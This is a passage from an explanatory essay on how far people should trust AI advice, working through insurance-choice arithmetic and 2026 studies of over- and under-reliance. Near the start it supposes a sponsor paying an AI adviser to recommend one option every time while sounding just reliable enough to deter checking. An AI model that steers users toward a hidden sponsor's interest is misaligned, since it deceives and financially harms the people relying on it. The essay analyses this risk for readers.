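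Advice can also discourage worthwhile checks. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) finds that AI advice can make people's final decisions worse even when they can gather more information after hearing it. Suppose a customer is choosing between A and B, and a conclusive check costs $100. Without advice, she would lose $150 on average by guessing, so she checks and always chooses correctly. If the AI recommends A, she expects to lose only $84 by choosing it without checking, so she skips the check and is wrong 28% of the time.

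She still comes out $16 ahead on average, because she saves the price of the check. But this depends on the 28% being right. If someone is paying her adviser to say "A" every time, she is wrong half the time and loses $150 on average, instead of the $100 she would have spent on the check without the advice. A sponsor can therefore benefit from an adviser that sounds just reliable enough to keep customers from checking.

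### Stakes, reversibility and acting in part

By the same calculation, the $20 check is worthwhile when a mistake would cost $30,000, even if the chance of error is one in a thousand. If a mistake would cost only $50, the customer should buy policy A without checking.

Being able to undo a decision reduces the loss from getting it wrong. If she can cancel for $10 and is sure to notice a mistake in time, bad advice costs her $2.80 on average, so it isn't worth paying $20 to check. But she can only undo mistakes she discovers in time. If she discovers half of them after the cancellation period, when a flood has already damaged the house, her expected loss is about $43 and she should check. A cancellation right is therefore worth much less for insurance than for headphones.

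When a decision involves an amount, the user can follow the advice partway. Many people do this intuitively. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide an imaginary pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw one of two AI recommendations, one riskier than the other, and could revise the division. About 81% did so, nearly all of them moving towards the recommendation, typically by about half. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios.

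Moving partway toward a recommendation limits a biased adviser's influence, as the trust region does, but still lets some bias through. An adviser meant to increase clients' risk would have achieved more than a third of the intended increase. Moving halfway is a calibrated response only if people would move a different distance for a different adviser. Participants knew only that an AI had produced the recommendation, and a short explanation of its reasoning made no detectable difference to how far they followed it. The advice changed how much risk they took but did not detectably improve their returns for that level of risk.

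### What too much and too little trust cost

In many experiments, people lose more by trusting AI too little than by trusting it too much, although most of the evidence on hidden incentives concerns people who trust too much. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten earlier datasets, covering more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

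| When the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | People decided wrongly in | Errors as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 66% | about 14% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 20% | about 3% |

Rejecting good advice caused about five times as many errors as accepting bad advice. If people had followed the AI whenever it disagreed with them, they would have been wrong in 13% of all cases instead of about 17%.

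Berger and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 4.5 percentage points when one person judged each case without seeing the AI's answer, and a second person, also unaided, decided the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

People who choose when to follow an AI's advice can do worse than if they had always followed it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Always following it would have meant relying on it correctly in 75% of cases, but participants did so in only 62% to 67%, depending on what the AI showed them. Some saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. They followed the AI more when the two agreed, although the researchers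 had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

People seem much more willing to believe an AI that talks. Jones and colleagues found that participants followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Their reliance on chatbots started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. A chatbot that argued for an answer was also much more persuasive than a one-line hint giving the same answer. The AI systems in Berger and colleagues' datasets mostly gave a bare verdict or a probability, which may be why people found them easier to ignore. Many people in those studies also knew the subject, whereas Jones and colleagues picked questions people tend to get wrong.

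Raising the stakes doesn't reliably make people more careful. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. It also made people far more confident and less willing to admit that they didn't know. With more at stake, confidence rose less, but accuracy fell by about as much.

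None of the AI systems in Berger and colleagues' or Mishra and colleagues' studies was working for a sponsor, so the results don't mean that people should follow chatbots more in general. They do show that suspicion can do harm even when it feels safe. In the insurance example, where a mistake costs $300, a customer who hears "B" but chooses at random loses $150 on average. Following the advice would have cost her $30, and the $20 check would have cost less still. Her $150 loss is also nearly twice the $84 she loses if she hears "A", the doubtful recommendation, and follows it without checking.
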